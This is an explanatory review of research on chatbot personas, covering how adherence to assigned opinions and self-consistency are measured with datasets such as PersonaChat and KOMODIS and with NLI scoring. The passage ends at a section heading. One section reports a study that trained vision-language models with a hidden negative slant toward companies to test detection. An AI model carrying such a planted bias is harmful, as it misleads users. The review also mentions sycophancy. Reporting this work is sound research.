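# Whether chatbots given a persona express their assigned opinions, and how consistency is measured

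## What it means to give a chatbot a persona and an opinion

In chatbot research, a persona is a description of a character that a designer tells or trains a chatbot to speak as. It can be a detective from a novel, a retired nurse, or a short list of likes and dislikes. Today's chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Services such as Character.ai offer chatbots with personas to the public, and researchers use these chatbots as stand-ins for people. *PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) mentions their use in medical training, social science experiments and product design. Many personas include an assigned opinion, a view that the designer gives the chatbot to express.

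Suppose a designer assigns a chatbot the opinion "dislikes Pulp Fiction". A user asks for a good crime film, and the chatbot recommends Pulp Fiction and praises the script. Some messages later, it complains that the film drags and that the violence is gratuitous. When the user points out the contradiction, the chatbot replies that it has never heard of Pulp Fiction. This conversation is invented, but Galetzka, Eneh and Schlangen (2020) constructed a very similar one in *A Corpus of Controlled Opinionated and Knowledgeable Movie Discussions* to illustrate a real weakness of early dialogue models. Those models were trained on conversations among many people, with no record of who held which view, and they learned to produce replies that fit the last message.

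### Three questions about one conversation

The praise conflicts with the opinion the designer assigned, so it is a failure of opinion adherence, which is the agreement between what the chatbot says about a target and its assigned opinion of that target. The complaint matches the assigned opinion but conflicts with the earlier praise. It therefore breaks self-consistency, which requires that the chatbot's replies not conflict with its earlier ones, whatever opinion the designer assigned. The sudden ignorance appears only after the user objects, which raises the further question of whether an assigned opinion lasts through a long conversation or a disagreement.

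A chatbot can do well on one of these and badly on another. If it is assigned to dislike Pulp Fiction but praises the film in every reply for an hour, its self-consistency is perfect and its adherence is nil. If it criticises the film when asked about it at the start of a new conversation, but gives way as soon as a user protests, it will still score highly on a test made of single questions. Such a test also can't detect persona drift, the gradual departure from the persona over many turns.

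*Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) drew roughly this distinction, separating replies that contradict an earlier reply from replies that contradict the persona. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) likewise scores replies separately against the prompt and against each other. Both papers compare replies with the whole persona, including its facts and opinions. This is persona consistency, which is broader than adherence to one opinion.

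A chatbot can avoid contradicting itself about Pulp Fiction by changing the subject whenever the film comes up, which makes consistency harder to measure. Kim and colleagues questioned a system that Abdulhai's group had trained for consistency, and found that 96% of its replies were free of contradiction, compared with 94% for human participants. But it gave a substantive answer in only 20% of turns, against 86% for the humans, and many of its replies had nothing to do with the question.

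Contradictions between opinions are also harder to define than they seem. Welleck and colleagues counted two statements as contradictory if the same persona would be unlikely to make both, so looking forward to a basketball game conflicts with disliking sporting events. Kim and colleagues left preferences and values out of their test because real people often hold views that seem to clash. Someone who dislikes sporting events may well look forward to one particular game. Galetzka and colleagues counted a change of opinion as a fault only if nothing in the conversation visibly prompted it. A chatbot that concedes a point to a good argument may be responding sensibly, but it fails a designer who wanted a fixed character.

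### Training and prompting

The two main ways to make a chatbot speak as a persona are to train the model on conversations held in character and to describe the character in the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the conversation.

The common format for personas comes from PersonaChat, a dataset that Zhang, Dinan and colleagues introduced in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018). Paid online workers wrote 1,155 personas, each of at least five short first-person sentences. The sample they were given began "I am a vegetarian. I like swimming. My father used to work for Ford." Pairs of workers then took one persona each and chatted to get to know each other, which produced 10,907 dialogues. Because people tend to repeat the wording of a profile, other workers rewrote the sentences so that a model could not rely on matching words. For example, "I like basketball" might become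 "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan".

Models trained on this data learned to predict the next human message from the conversation and the persona. In somewhat simplified notation from *Personalizing Dialogue Agents via Meta-Learning* (Lin, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), the model estimates P(reply | earlier turns, persona sentences). The simplest version from Zhang and colleagues placed the persona sentences before the conversation. A more elaborate one weighted each persona sentence by its similarity to the conversation, then added the weighted sentences to its representation of the conversation before ranking possible replies. Lin and colleagues tried dropping the persona sentences and adapting the model to a few dialogues by the same character.

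PersonaChat is limited as a test of assigned opinions. Its personas consist mostly of facts and everyday tastes, and one of its main measures of success was whether a model could pick the real next message out of twenty candidates. That measure rewards imitating the human speaker and tests adherence to the persona only indirectly. In the sample dialogue that Zhang and colleagues print, one speaker's profile includes a hatred of Mexican food, but the conversation covers children, Game of Thrones and Cheetos and never mentions Mexican food, so adherence to that opinion can't be scored. A test of an assigned opinion has to bring its subject into the conversation.

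A designer can give a modern model a persona by writing an instruction, without special training. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) describes the usual form, "You are a/n [identity]", with identities such as a chief financial officer or an advocate for an environmental organisation. It treats "I am a/n [identity]" as a different intervention because that sentence describes the user. The model may then echo the user's presumed views, a tendency known as sycophancy. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment that tests which ideology has more influence when the prompt assigns the model one and the user signals another.

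A chatbot instructed to adopt a persona sometimes still answers as an AI assistant. In an example from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a prompt told Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that it was a researcher. When asked who it was, the model described the job and then added, "I don't have personal experiences, emotions, or opinions". Such an answer expresses no position, so a scorer has to decide whether to count it as a failure to adhere to the persona or as no answer.

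The evidence is mixed on whether prompts and retrieval work better than persona training. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, the three best groups of chatbots all relied on prompts or on retrieving stored text during the conversation, and the two worst had special persona training. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) came closer to the opposite result in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, wrote a false claim that the figure would have accepted into its side of the conversation (for instance, that light travels through an invisible aether), and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

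The model stood by such claims 14% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, which here means further training on 300 in-character answers per persona. It stood by them 62% of the time after Open Character Training, which trains the model on answers guided by a written account of the character's voice and worldview, and then on self-descriptions in character. With prompting alone, it stood by them less often than after either kind of training. A prompt was still enough for the model to give its identity in character in every test, and Sturgeon and colleagues observed that it often stayed in character while taking the claim back.

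The comparison by Sturgeon and colleagues is cleaner than the one by Kim and colleagues because it varied the method and kept the model the same. Kim and colleagues compared finished systems built on different models, and tested mostly biographical facts. But a false claim about physics differs from a taste, because the model has learned the correct answer and can revert to it, whereas there is no correct answer about whether Pulp Fiction is good. The 14% may therefore understate how well a fine-tuned chatbot would defend a taste.

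### Why opinions about famous things are a harder test than facts

*Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) observes that evaluations of role-playing chatbots have focused on whether they reproduce facts about the persona. A fact like "I have a dog" is among the easiest things to assign, because nothing in the model's training text bears on whether this character has one. Opinions about named entities can be harder to assign. A named entity is a particular person, place, organisation or work referred to by name, such as an actor or a film, and if it is famous, the training text is full of other people's views of it.

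*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson et al., 2024) illustrates the influence of such learned associations with two questions. When a model is told that Harry hugged Voldemort and asked how friendly Harry Potter and Lord Voldemort are, what it learned about their feud should affect its answer. When it is told that Susie hugged Alia and asked how friendly they are, it has only the hug to go on. To measure the effect, the paper defines a susceptibility score, H(answer) − H(answer | context), where H is the model's uncertainty about the answer to a question about the entity. The score is the average drop in that uncertainty when the model reads a sentence of context before the question. A score of zero means that the context makes no difference.

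Du and colleagues tested 122 kinds of question on a model called Pythia-6.9b. Real, familiar entities had significantly lower scores than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds when the question was open, and for 61 when it called for yes or no. The questions were mainly factual (official languages, capitals), and the model is small by current standards, so these results don't directly show that a prompt will struggle to shift a model's view of a famous film. However, the gap between familiar and invented entities generally widened as the models got larger.

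It is better established that models already have evaluations of famous people. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to tell them about each of 3,991 political figures, without assigning a persona or asking for an opinion. In a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked what the writer of the description probably thought of the person. The ratings varied with the language of the prompt and the region where the model came from. Models from American companies, prompted in English, described Hong Kong opposition politicians more favourably than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did. A designer who assigns an opinion of such a figure is therefore overriding an existing evaluation, whose strength depends on the model and the language.

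Chatbots seem to approve of films by default. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Generative User Simulators for Conversational Recommendation*, Yoon, He and colleagues (2024) had models play film viewers identified only by a title and surname, and asked whether they had liked a given film. One older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, answered yes every time for the well-known films. For GPT-4 and the same films, assigning each viewer a degree of pickiness raised the correlation between the share of simulated viewers who liked a film and its average human rating from 0.24 to 0.75. This suggests that models would find it harder to play a persona who dislikes *Pulp Fiction* than one who likes it, although Yoon and colleagues never assigned a view of a particular film.

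Opinions also vary in strength, and models lose some of these differences. A stance is a position on a stated target, which can be for, against or neutral, or a point on a finer scale. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) told a model to argue for one of five stances on a debate proposition, from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly". A separate run of the same model then read the argument and named its stance. With GPT-5.4, the reader recovered "Disagree strongly" 98% of the time but plain "Disagree" only 14% of the time. The typical error was to turn a moderate view into an extreme one. A small comparison with human readers, on a single proposition, suggests that both the writing and the reading contribute. A model should therefore easily convey that its persona can't stand *Pulp Fiction*, but may have more difficulty conveying that the persona finds it a bit overrated.

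An opinion can also be hard to recognise. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, distinguished stance from sentiment, the positive or negative tone of the language, and pointed out that a text can reveal a stance on a target it never mentions. In an example from *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), someone who attacks Mitt Romney in a tweet probably favours Barack Obama. Tone can also mislead. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) notes that calling a policy "harsh but necessary" expresses support for it. Human reviewers in Yoon and colleagues' data could be even less direct, describing a film as "suitable for background noise". Counting phrases like "I think" does not solve the problem, because *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) found that most of the models it tested answered neutral questions by taking positions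 with almost no first-person wording.

### Two ways to score replies automatically

Thousands of conversations are too many to score by hand, so most studies use one of two automatic methods. One is natural language inference (NLI), the task of classifying whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral to another. Researchers pair a chatbot's reply with a persona sentence, or with an earlier reply, and run a trained classifier on the pair. The classifier should label "I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor" as a contradiction. Welleck and colleagues state that this method assumes every contradiction fits within two sentences, but some do not. In tests by Kim and colleagues, one chatbot made three statements that conflict only when taken together: it named its spouse, later said that this person had died in 2004, and later still dated its marriage certificate to 2018.

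A model judge is a language model that labels or scores another model's replies according to written instructions. For example, *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) uses a judge that scores texts from 1 to 5, where 1 means the text mentions only positive aspects of the subject and 2 means about 90% of it is positive. A judge is better suited to opinions than a classifier of sentence pairs because it can read a whole conversation and work out what a word like "it" refers to.

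A language model used as a judge also has preferences of its own. *JudgeProfile* (2026) includes a case in which a user greets Obi-Wan Kenobi, the Star Wars character. In one reply the chatbot plays the Jedi master, and in the other it explains that it is only an artificial intelligence. Of 21 language models, 12 preferred the disclaimer. Six of the seven human raters preferred the in-character reply, and the seventh picked neither. This single contested example doesn't show how often such splits occur, but a judge with that preference would mark a chatbot down for staying in character.

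## Models trained on opinions about films, actors and other named entities

In 2020 Galetzka and colleagues published KOMODIS (Knowledgeable and Opinionated Movie Discussions), a corpus of conversations between pairs of online workers. The researchers told both workers in a pair to talk about the same film and gave each a short list of opinions about the film and the people and things connected with it. This made it unlikely that they would finish a conversation without touching on their assigned opinions, as speakers in PersonaChat could. The researchers also trained a chatbot on the corpus.

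### How the speakers got their opinions

*Investigating and Improving Background Context Consistency in Neural Conversation Models* (Galetzka, 2022), a doctoral thesis about the corpus and its successors, lists six grades of opinion: favourite, strong like, like, dislike, strong dislike, and not knowing the film or person at all. No grade covered indifference or mixed feelings. A program drew the grades at random, picking the extreme ones less often, and turned each into a sentence such as "I really don't like" followed by a title. The opinions also covered genres, countries of production and whether the film's age rating was right.

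Each speaker who was supposed to know the film also received two to four facts from IMDb, such as the release year or trivia about an actor. Galetzka chose the 500 films with the most trivia, so the selection probably favours famous films.

The two profiles in a pair could be identical, complementary or conflicting. In complementary pairs, one speaker knew something the other didn't. In conflicting pairs, the speakers had different opinions but were never given contradictory facts, because one of those facts would have been false and the researchers wanted arguments about taste rather than about facts such as release dates.

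One pair discussed *Raging Bull*. The first speaker was assigned to like the film and the second to dislike it, and both were assigned to admire its writer, Jake LaMotta, and to dislike American films. The first speaker called the film great, the second called it terrible, and they agreed about LaMotta. To make sense of this random combination of views, the second speaker suggested that they might have disliked the film because they disliked the United States in general, which is a broader opinion than the assigned dislike of American films. The first speaker said they "love" the film, though their profile only had them like it, so people playing a persona evidently exaggerate their assigned opinions too.

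Galetzka and colleagues collected 8,000 conversations, discarded 1,032 in which one worker had not responded or had received a bad rating from the other, and added a second batch. The finished corpus has 7,519 dialogues by 569 workers, with an average of 13.8 messages per dialogue. The training, tuning and test portions have no films in common, so a model trained on the corpus is tested on films that did not come up in its training dialogues.

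### Checking the human writers

A model can learn to express assigned opinions from these dialogues only if the workers expressed the opinions they were assigned. Galetzka and colleagues built an automatic check for this. Their example is the sentence "I enjoy Pulp Fiction, but Bruce Willis performed poorly."

The program first has to find the named entities. Workers misspell and shorten titles, so it looks for exact matches and then for near matches, using measures of similarity in meaning and spelling. It also has a record of which film the two workers are supposed to discuss, which helps. In a comparison with 50 dialogues that an assistant annotated by hand, about 98% of the program's matches were correct, and it found about 92% of the mentions. Across the corpus, 93.1% of the entities in the profiles came up in the conversation, so most of the assigned opinions can be tested.

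The program next replaced indirect references with the names they stood for. If the worker had written "I enjoy it", "it" would become "Pulp Fiction". The researchers used CoreNLP, a standard toolkit for analysing text, to resolve these references. It had trouble with long titles and unusual names, so they temporarily swapped in names that it handled well. They also discarded its results for "I" and "you", which in a chat refer to the speakers and not to an actor.

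The third step splits the sentence. CoreNLP parses it into a grammar tree, and the program follows the branches down to the smallest clauses that contain a noun. It then attaches leftover words, such as "but", to a neighbouring clause, as long as the result has no more than two different nouns. This splits the example into "I enjoy Pulp Fiction" and "but Bruce Willis performed poorly". Galetzka explains that a limit of one noun would break up "I like the movie Pulp Fiction".

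A sentiment classifier then labels each piece on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. When the researchers ran it on the whole sentence, it returned "negative", which would have recorded the speaker as disliking *Pulp Fiction*. When they ran it on the separate pieces, it returned "positive" for the film and "negative" for the actor. Finally, the program compares each label with the opinion in the speaker's profile.

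Even when every step works, the method measures something slightly different from the assigned opinion. Someone who likes Bruce Willis can still think he performed poorly in one film.

In practice the steps often failed. The classifier labelled 53% of all mentions neutral, although the profiles contained no neutral opinions. Its labels agreed with the profiles in 80.1% of cases. Galetzka and colleagues do not state which cases they counted, but presumably they included only mentions labelled positive or negative, since a neutral label could not match any profile.

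The researchers judged this too imprecise, so they checked 50 random dialogues by hand. They found 270 mentions where the writers expressed the assigned opinion, 8 where they contradicted it and 99 that were neutral, for instance because the speaker was only saying where the film was shot. The researchers reported 97% adherence, which is 270 out of 278 and excludes the neutral mentions. Of all 377 mentions, 72% matched the assigned opinion, 26% were neutral and 2% contradicted it.

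Leaving out neutral mentions is reasonable for human speakers, who can't give an opinion in every sentence about a film, but it would let a chatbot score well by avoiding opinions. If the writers kept to their opinions 97% of the time and the program found agreement in only 80.1% of cases, most of the apparent lapses were the program's mistakes. The program would have made a chatbot that kept to its opinions as well as these writers did look much less consistent than it was.

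### The chatbot trained on KOMODIS

The researchers trained the original GPT, a 12-layer model that was small by later standards, first on books and then on the film dialogues. Its input was the profile followed by the conversation so far, as in the simplest PersonaChat model.

In the 2020 paper, each grade of opinion in the input had its own embedding, the list of numbers by which a model represents a word or symbol. "Strong dislike" therefore reached the model as a single symbol tied to a film or person. The researchers also replaced names with placeholders, so that Bruce Willis became a generic actor. This would make the task easier than it is for the designer of a modern chatbot, because a model that never sees the name can't use what it has learned about Bruce Willis.

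However, the models that people later rated seem to have used real names and opinions written out as sentences instead. In the thesis, Galetzka compares several versions, and the scores printed in the 2020 paper belong to versions of this kind. The thesis also describes the rated models this way. In one comparison, the model picked the right next message out of twenty 74% of the time with real names and 63% with placeholders.

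The more interesting idea concerned the training. Besides predicting the next message word by word, the model had to pick the real next message out of four candidates. With L for the error that training tries to reduce, the total was

L = ½ L_words + L_choice

where L_words is the sum of −log P(word | everything before it) over the message, and L_choice is −log P(correct candidate | the four candidates).

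In the first version of the model, the three wrong candidates were random messages from other dialogues about the same film. A model can often reject those because they don't follow from what the other speaker just said. In the second version, the researchers chose wrong candidates that mentioned the same entity with a different sentiment, where possible. If the real message praised Bruce Willis, a wrong candidate might be a complaint about him, which made the assigned opinion useful for picking the real message. The sentiment labels came from the automatic check, and Galetzka kept only those that agreed with the speaker's profile, which removed many of the check's errors. To reply, the finished chatbot drafted four messages and used the same choosing mechanism to help select one.

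The harder wrong answers raised the model's success at picking the right message out of twenty from 74% to 79%. Online workers then chatted with both versions about a film, without being told that their partner was a bot, and rated the conversation from 1 to 5. The average rating for fit with the intended character rose from 3.86 to 4.01, compared with 4.55 for human dialogues. The rating for overall consistency barely changed, from 4.03 to 4.05, compared with 4.36 for human dialogues.

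Galetzka and colleagues call the improvement in personality significant but report no test. If the 240 conversations with the chatbots were split evenly between the two versions, the difference of 0.15 is about 1.7 standard errors, slightly below the usual threshold for significance. The gap between the chatbots and the humans is harder to interpret because workers who rated the human dialogues read them afterwards, whereas those who rated a chatbot had just been talking to it. Readers can check a finished transcript against the profile, while people who have just been in the conversation may be more forgiving or more irritated.

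The ratings also cover the whole conversation, and the 2020 paper doesn't count how often the chatbot voiced its assigned opinions. Its authors report sometimes noticing inconsistent opinions when they tried the models themselves. In one sample dialogue, the chatbot stuck to its dislike of *Jurassic World* through four replies. In another, it said that it didn't like *Saw*, and when the user changed the subject to reading books, it repeated that it didn't like the movie, which was consistent but off topic.

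The thesis offers an explanation for the lapses. When the model is asked whether it likes Bruce Willis, it gives "not" a high probability after "I do", whether its profile lists him as a favourite or as someone it dislikes. "Not" is a common word, and it can be correct there even for a fan of Willis, who could truthfully say, "I do not like Samuel L. Jackson, but Bruce Willis is great!" Because the model generates one word at a time, it can produce "not" before it has selected the name that will follow. After "not", the most likely continuation is to name the person in the question.

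### A count of the opinions

A year later, some of the same researchers trained new models on KOMODIS and reported the missing count. *Space Efficient Context Encoding for Non-Task-Oriented Dialogue Generation with Graph Attention Transformer* (Galetzka, Rose and colleagues, 2021) is mainly about fitting more background knowledge into a model's limited input. The researchers used GPT-2, the successor of the earlier model, and compared ways of writing a profile. Two were ordinary text, either full sentences or bare triples such as "Pulp Fiction, release year, 1994". The compact alternatives listed each name and relation only once and restricted which parts of the profile the model could relate to one another, so that Bruce Willis was connected to his film but not to its release year.

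Four colleagues chatted with the models. Twenty other people then read the conversations next to the profiles and marked every chatbot message that correctly expressed a fact or opinion or contradicted one. The score was

precision = correct uses / (correct uses + contradictions)

which is the same formula that gave the human writers their 97%.

| How the model received its profile | Precision on facts | Precision on opinions | Rated consistency (1–7) | Share of pairwise choices won |
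|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | 0.74 | 0.50 | 4.1 | 12.5% |
| Triples | 0.69 | 0.71 | 4.0 | 43.8% |
| Compact, in series, less background | 0.74 | 0.36 | 4.5 | 66.7% |
| Compact, in series, more background | 0.73 | 0.43 | 4.2 | 62.5% |
| Compact, in parallel, less background | 0.70 | 0.33 | 4.5 | 56.3% |
| Compact, in parallel, more background | 0.72 | 0.57 | 4.6 | 60.0% |

("In series" and "in parallel" are two layouts of the compact format. The last column shows how often readers would rather have talked to that chatbot than to the one in the dialogue they saw beside it.)

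The six models performed similarly on facts, but their precision on opinions ranged from 0.33 to 0.71. A precision of 0.33 means two contradictions for every correct opinion. Choosing between praise and criticism at random would give a precision of about 0.5, and three of the models scored lower. Even the best model scored far below the human writers.

I would not put much weight on the ranking of the six formats.

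Each score is based on about 20 dialogues, and the two text formats scored 0.50 and 0.71 even though they carry much the same information. The gap between facts and opinions is more reliable, because it appears in five of the six models. The paper's main conclusion, that the compact format saves space without reducing precision, holds only for facts.

The model with the best precision on opinions had the lowest rating for consistency, and the readers' favourite contradicted its assigned opinions more often than it expressed them. Ratings varied so much between readers that the differences in consistency are not statistically significant, so this is no evidence that people prefer unfaithful chatbots. But nothing in the table suggests that readers' impressions of consistency can replace a count of how often a model expresses or contradicts its assigned opinions. This is partly because readers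 were told to rate each conversation without regard to the assigned facts and opinions, so their ratings are closer to a measure of self-consistency than of adherence.

Galetzka also tried to automate the count with a classifier trained on 3,683 examples derived from KOMODIS. In 50 human dialogues, it identified 76% of the correctly expressed opinions and misclassified 20% as contradictions. In the output of one of the trained models, it identified 72%. Galetzka concluded that the classifier was not good enough and relied on human readers.

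Some later work has used the KOMODIS corpus for purposes other than studying opinions. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2023) used it as an extra test of a method for bringing facts into replies, and scored those results only with automatic metrics.

### Personas made from real debates

The opinions in KOMODIS are drawn independently, so a model can't use a speaker's dislike of a film to predict their other opinions. Scialom, Tekiroğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Stance-based Personas for Opinionated Dialogues*, started from the views of real people instead. They collected 241,882 claims from Kialo, a debate website where users add claims for or against a thesis or an earlier claim. Most of the claims support or oppose propositions, such as that a universal basic income helps the economy, rather than named people or works.

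They represented a user's persona either as at most five of the user's own claims or as a list of debates with a tally of how often the user had argued for and against, for example twice in favour of giving up meat and never against. Neither necessarily includes an opinion on the question at hand, so the model has to work out what such a person would probably say rather than repeat an assigned opinion.

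Scialom and colleagues first tested whether a small model called T5 could predict if a particular user's reply to a claim would support or oppose it. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed and false answers, was 40.80 without a persona and 64.75 with five random claims by the user. Not all of the gain came from reading the persona, because the score also rose from 44.50 to 57.05 for users with no earlier claims, about whom the model given personas had nothing to read. The gain was roughly twice as large for users with earlier claims, and that difference is better evidence that their other opinions helped.

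The researchers then had the model write the reply. It did best when they trained it with random claims by the user but gave it the most relevant ones when it wrote replies. A model trained with relevant claims throughout tended to copy them. Three professional English speakers scored 50 replies from 1 to 5 for relevance to the persona. Replies written without a persona averaged 1.60, the best model's replies 2.20, and the real users' replies 2.60.

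The real users' low score shows that a person's debate record only loosely predicts what they say next. The best model closed 60% of the gap between the no-persona score and the real users' score, but even the real users scored below the midpoint of the scale. The scale also measures relevance rather than agreement, so a reply that attacks vegetarianism is relevant to a vegetarian persona even though it contradicts it.

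In a demonstration with three invented personas, an artist and a doctor argued for a basic income and a liberal argued against it. The researchers had set each persona's side by hand, so the example doesn't show that the persona determined the stance. The doctor first repeated a sentence from its persona about how long medical training takes, then said that a basic income was important.

These results all concern single replies to single claims. Scialom and colleagues left multi-turn conversations to future work, so their results don't show whether a persona would keep its view after an opponent replied.

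### Models that absorb a view from their training text

Few published studies since 2021 have trained a chatbot on assigned opinions about named entities and then counted how often it expressed them in conversation. The closest later studies build the opinion into the model itself and test it with short, isolated outputs.

Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022), in *CommunityLM*, trained one copy of GPT-2 on 4.7 million tweets by American users who followed only Democratic politicians, and another on as many tweets by users who followed only Republican ones. The researchers did not specify opinions for either model. They wanted to see whether each model's output would reflect its community's opinions of 16 public figures, including Joe Biden and Anthony Fauci, and 14 groups, such as labor unions and feminists.

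The researchers gave each model the beginning of a sentence, such as "Joe Biden is the", and had it complete the sentence 1,000 times. A classifier scored each completion as negative, neutral or positive, and they used the average as the model's stance. For each of the 30 targets, they compared the two models' averages to see which party was warmer toward it, then checked the answer against a national survey from April 2020. The answers matched the survey for 97.33% of targets, averaged over five runs, or about 29 of the 30.

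That is a good result, but the test was easy, since averaging the sentiment of real tweets that mentioned the target by surname also got 28 right. An early version of GPT-3 with no extra training got 28 too when the prompt began "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think", but with three other wordings of the rest of the prompt it got only 25. The trained models were also sensitive to wording, and about two thirds of their completions that Jiang and colleagues checked appeared in the training tweets.

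An average over 1,000 completions can be right even when the individual completions disagree with one another. After "Dr. Fauci is a", the Republican model's most likely next word was "liar", with a probability of 2.96%, but "hero" had a probability of 2.13%. As a chatbot, the model would have called Fauci a hero about seven times for every ten times it called him a liar. Jiang and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from individual outputs. They wanted to survey a community, where such variety is realistic because people disagree, but it would be a failure in a persona with one assigned opinion. *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026) still recommends Jiang and colleagues' method for mapping where partisan views are common.

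*VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, July 2026) comes closer to giving models a fixed opinion, though its subject is tampering rather than personas. To find a way to detect models with a hidden slant, the researchers trained three models that answer questions about images (LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and InternVL2) to be negative about Uber, Starbucks, Boeing, Volkswagen or TikTok. For each company, they used only 100 questions with negative answers, mixed with 100 balanced ones on unrelated subjects.

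Before this training, GPT-5.2 judged an average of 5% to 7% of the models' answers about the companies to be negative. Afterwards the averages were 85% for LLaVA-1.5, 71% for InternVL2 and 56% for Qwen2-VL. When shown a Boeing factory and asked what it knew about the company, LLaVA-1.5 originally described an aerospace manufacturer. After training, it mentioned cost-cutting and crashes. The averages for the other four companies changed by at most two percentage points. Training on harmless examples left the share of negative answers at 12.7%, so the increase came from the negative content rather than the extra training itself.

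These figures are far better than the ones for KOMODIS, but the task was easier. A model that Liao and colleagues trained against Boeing had to be negative about Boeing every time. A KOMODIS model was trained on speakers who loved a film as well as speakers who hated it, so it had to take its opinion from the profile it was given. Training fixed opinions into a model could suit a designer who wants a single character with a few permanent dislikes, but a designer who wants many characters needs either a model that follows profiles or a separately trained copy for each character.

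Even when given a permanent dislike, Qwen2-VL gave a neutral or positive answer 44% of the time. Some of those answers may be consistent with the dislike, since someone who dislikes a company can still describe neutrally what it does. Liao and colleagues asked each question separately, so the model had no earlier answers to contradict and no user challenged what it said.

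## Classifiers that detect contradictions of a persona

Galetzka used human readers because an automatic classifier missed too many of the opinions that speakers expressed. Researchers working with PersonaChat had already spent several years trying to automate nearly the same task with natural language inference (NLI), which compares sentences two at a time. Language models acting as judges now do most of this work, but some of the classifiers' faults remain.

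### How Dialogue NLI produced its labels

In 2018 Welleck and colleagues built an NLI dataset, Dialogue NLI, from PersonaChat. A classifier trained instead on SNLI, a general dataset derived from image captions, labelled only 47% of the Dialogue NLI test pairs correctly, compared with 35% for always guessing the most common label.

Labelling hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs by hand would have been expensive, so online workers instead reduced each of 10,832 persona sentences to a triple. For example, "I have a pet dog" became (I, have_pet, dog). A program then attached the same triple to a chat message if the speaker's persona included that sentence and the message either contained the word "dog" or was worded very much like the sentence.

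The labels followed from the triples. Two sentences with the same triple entailed each other. To create contradictions, the researchers paired sentences whose triples differed in one part:

- the relation, so that disliking cooking contradicts liking it
- the object, so that being short contradicts being tall
- a number, so that having three sisters contradicts having four

Neutral pairs combined unrelated facts, such as owning a car and having pets. The researchers also treated a message as neutral if the program found no triple for it.

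This gave them 310,110 training pairs. Their best classifier labelled 88% of the test pairs correctly, and 92% of the 12,376 whose labels at least two of three workers had confirmed. However, these figures are little guide to how well it detects contradictory opinions. Only the swapped relations pair a like with a dislike, and they account for just 323 of the confirmed pairs, some of which are about possessions instead.

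Welleck and colleagues also used the classifier to stop a chatbot from contradicting its persona. Their chatbot chose each reply from a list of candidates, and they lowered the score of any candidate that the classifier flagged:

new score = s − λ(s₁ − s_k) × c

Here s is the candidate's original score, and s₁ and s_k are the scores of the first and k-th candidates on the list. The term c is the classifier's confidence in the candidate's worst contradiction of any persona sentence, or zero if it finds none. The researchers set the penalty strength λ to 1 and k to 10, so a top candidate dropped to tenth place if the classifier was certain that it contradicted the persona.

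In one example, the persona loved country music, but the chatbot's top two candidate replies were "yes. I do not like country though" and "I hate country music. you?" The penalty moved both below "i really like country. do you have any pets?"

On a test set about likes and dislikes, the share of top choices that contradicted the persona fell from 17.6% to 4.1%. The test favoured the classifier, because the researchers had used the same triples to pick the contradictory candidates and to label the classifier's training data. When people chatted with the system and marked its contradictions, the share marked fell from 25% to 16%, adjusted for how strict or lenient each rater was.

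### The C score, worked by hand

Lin and colleagues turned this kind of classifier into a measure of persona consistency in 2019. Later papers usually credit it to Madotto, who shared the first authorship. For a reply u and a persona with m sentences p₁ to p_m,

C(u) = NLI(u, p₁) + … + NLI(u, p_m)

where NLI is +1 if the reply entails the sentence, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it contradicts the sentence.

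Suppose a chatbot's persona is "I dislike Pulp Fiction. I love old musicals. I am a nurse. I have two cats." The table shows three invented replies to a question about the film and the label this kind of classifier would probably give each one.

| Reply | Dislikes the film | Loves musicals | Nurse | Two cats | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I really don't like Pulp Fiction." | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
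| "I walked out after twenty minutes and asked for a refund." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Pulp Fiction is one of my favourite films." | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The score works well for the first and third replies. The second expresses the assigned opinion at least as strongly as the first, but gets the same score as "How are you today?" The training data may contribute to this mistake. The labelling program would usually have found no triple for a message that implied a dislike without naming its object, and the researchers used messages without triples as neutral examples.

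Pronouns cause a similar problem. If the user asks about Pulp Fiction and the chatbot replies "I can't stand it", the classifier compares only the reply with the persona, so it can't tell what "it" refers to. Descriptions are also difficult, because to score "Tarantino's second film is a mess", a classifier has to identify the film as Pulp Fiction.

A reply can also make several claims. For example, "Pulp Fiction is a masterpiece. I'm a nurse, so I watch it after night shifts with my two cats" contradicts the assigned opinion (−1) but matches the job and the cats (+2). Its total score is 1, the same as the reply that correctly stated the dislike.

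The easiest way to get a high score is to recite the persona. The reply "I dislike Pulp Fiction, I love old musicals, I'm a nurse and I have two cats" earns 4, the maximum, whatever the user asked. Human replies averaged 0.33 in a test by Lin and colleagues, because people seldom restate their profile. Lin and colleagues' best chatbot scored 0.20, and an ordinary chatbot that received the persona sentences as input scored 0.07.

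A designer who cares about one opinion could run the classifier on the film sentence alone. Mentioning the cats or other parts of the persona would then neither raise the score nor offset praise for the film. Indirect opinions and pronouns would still be a problem.

### Contradictions written by people

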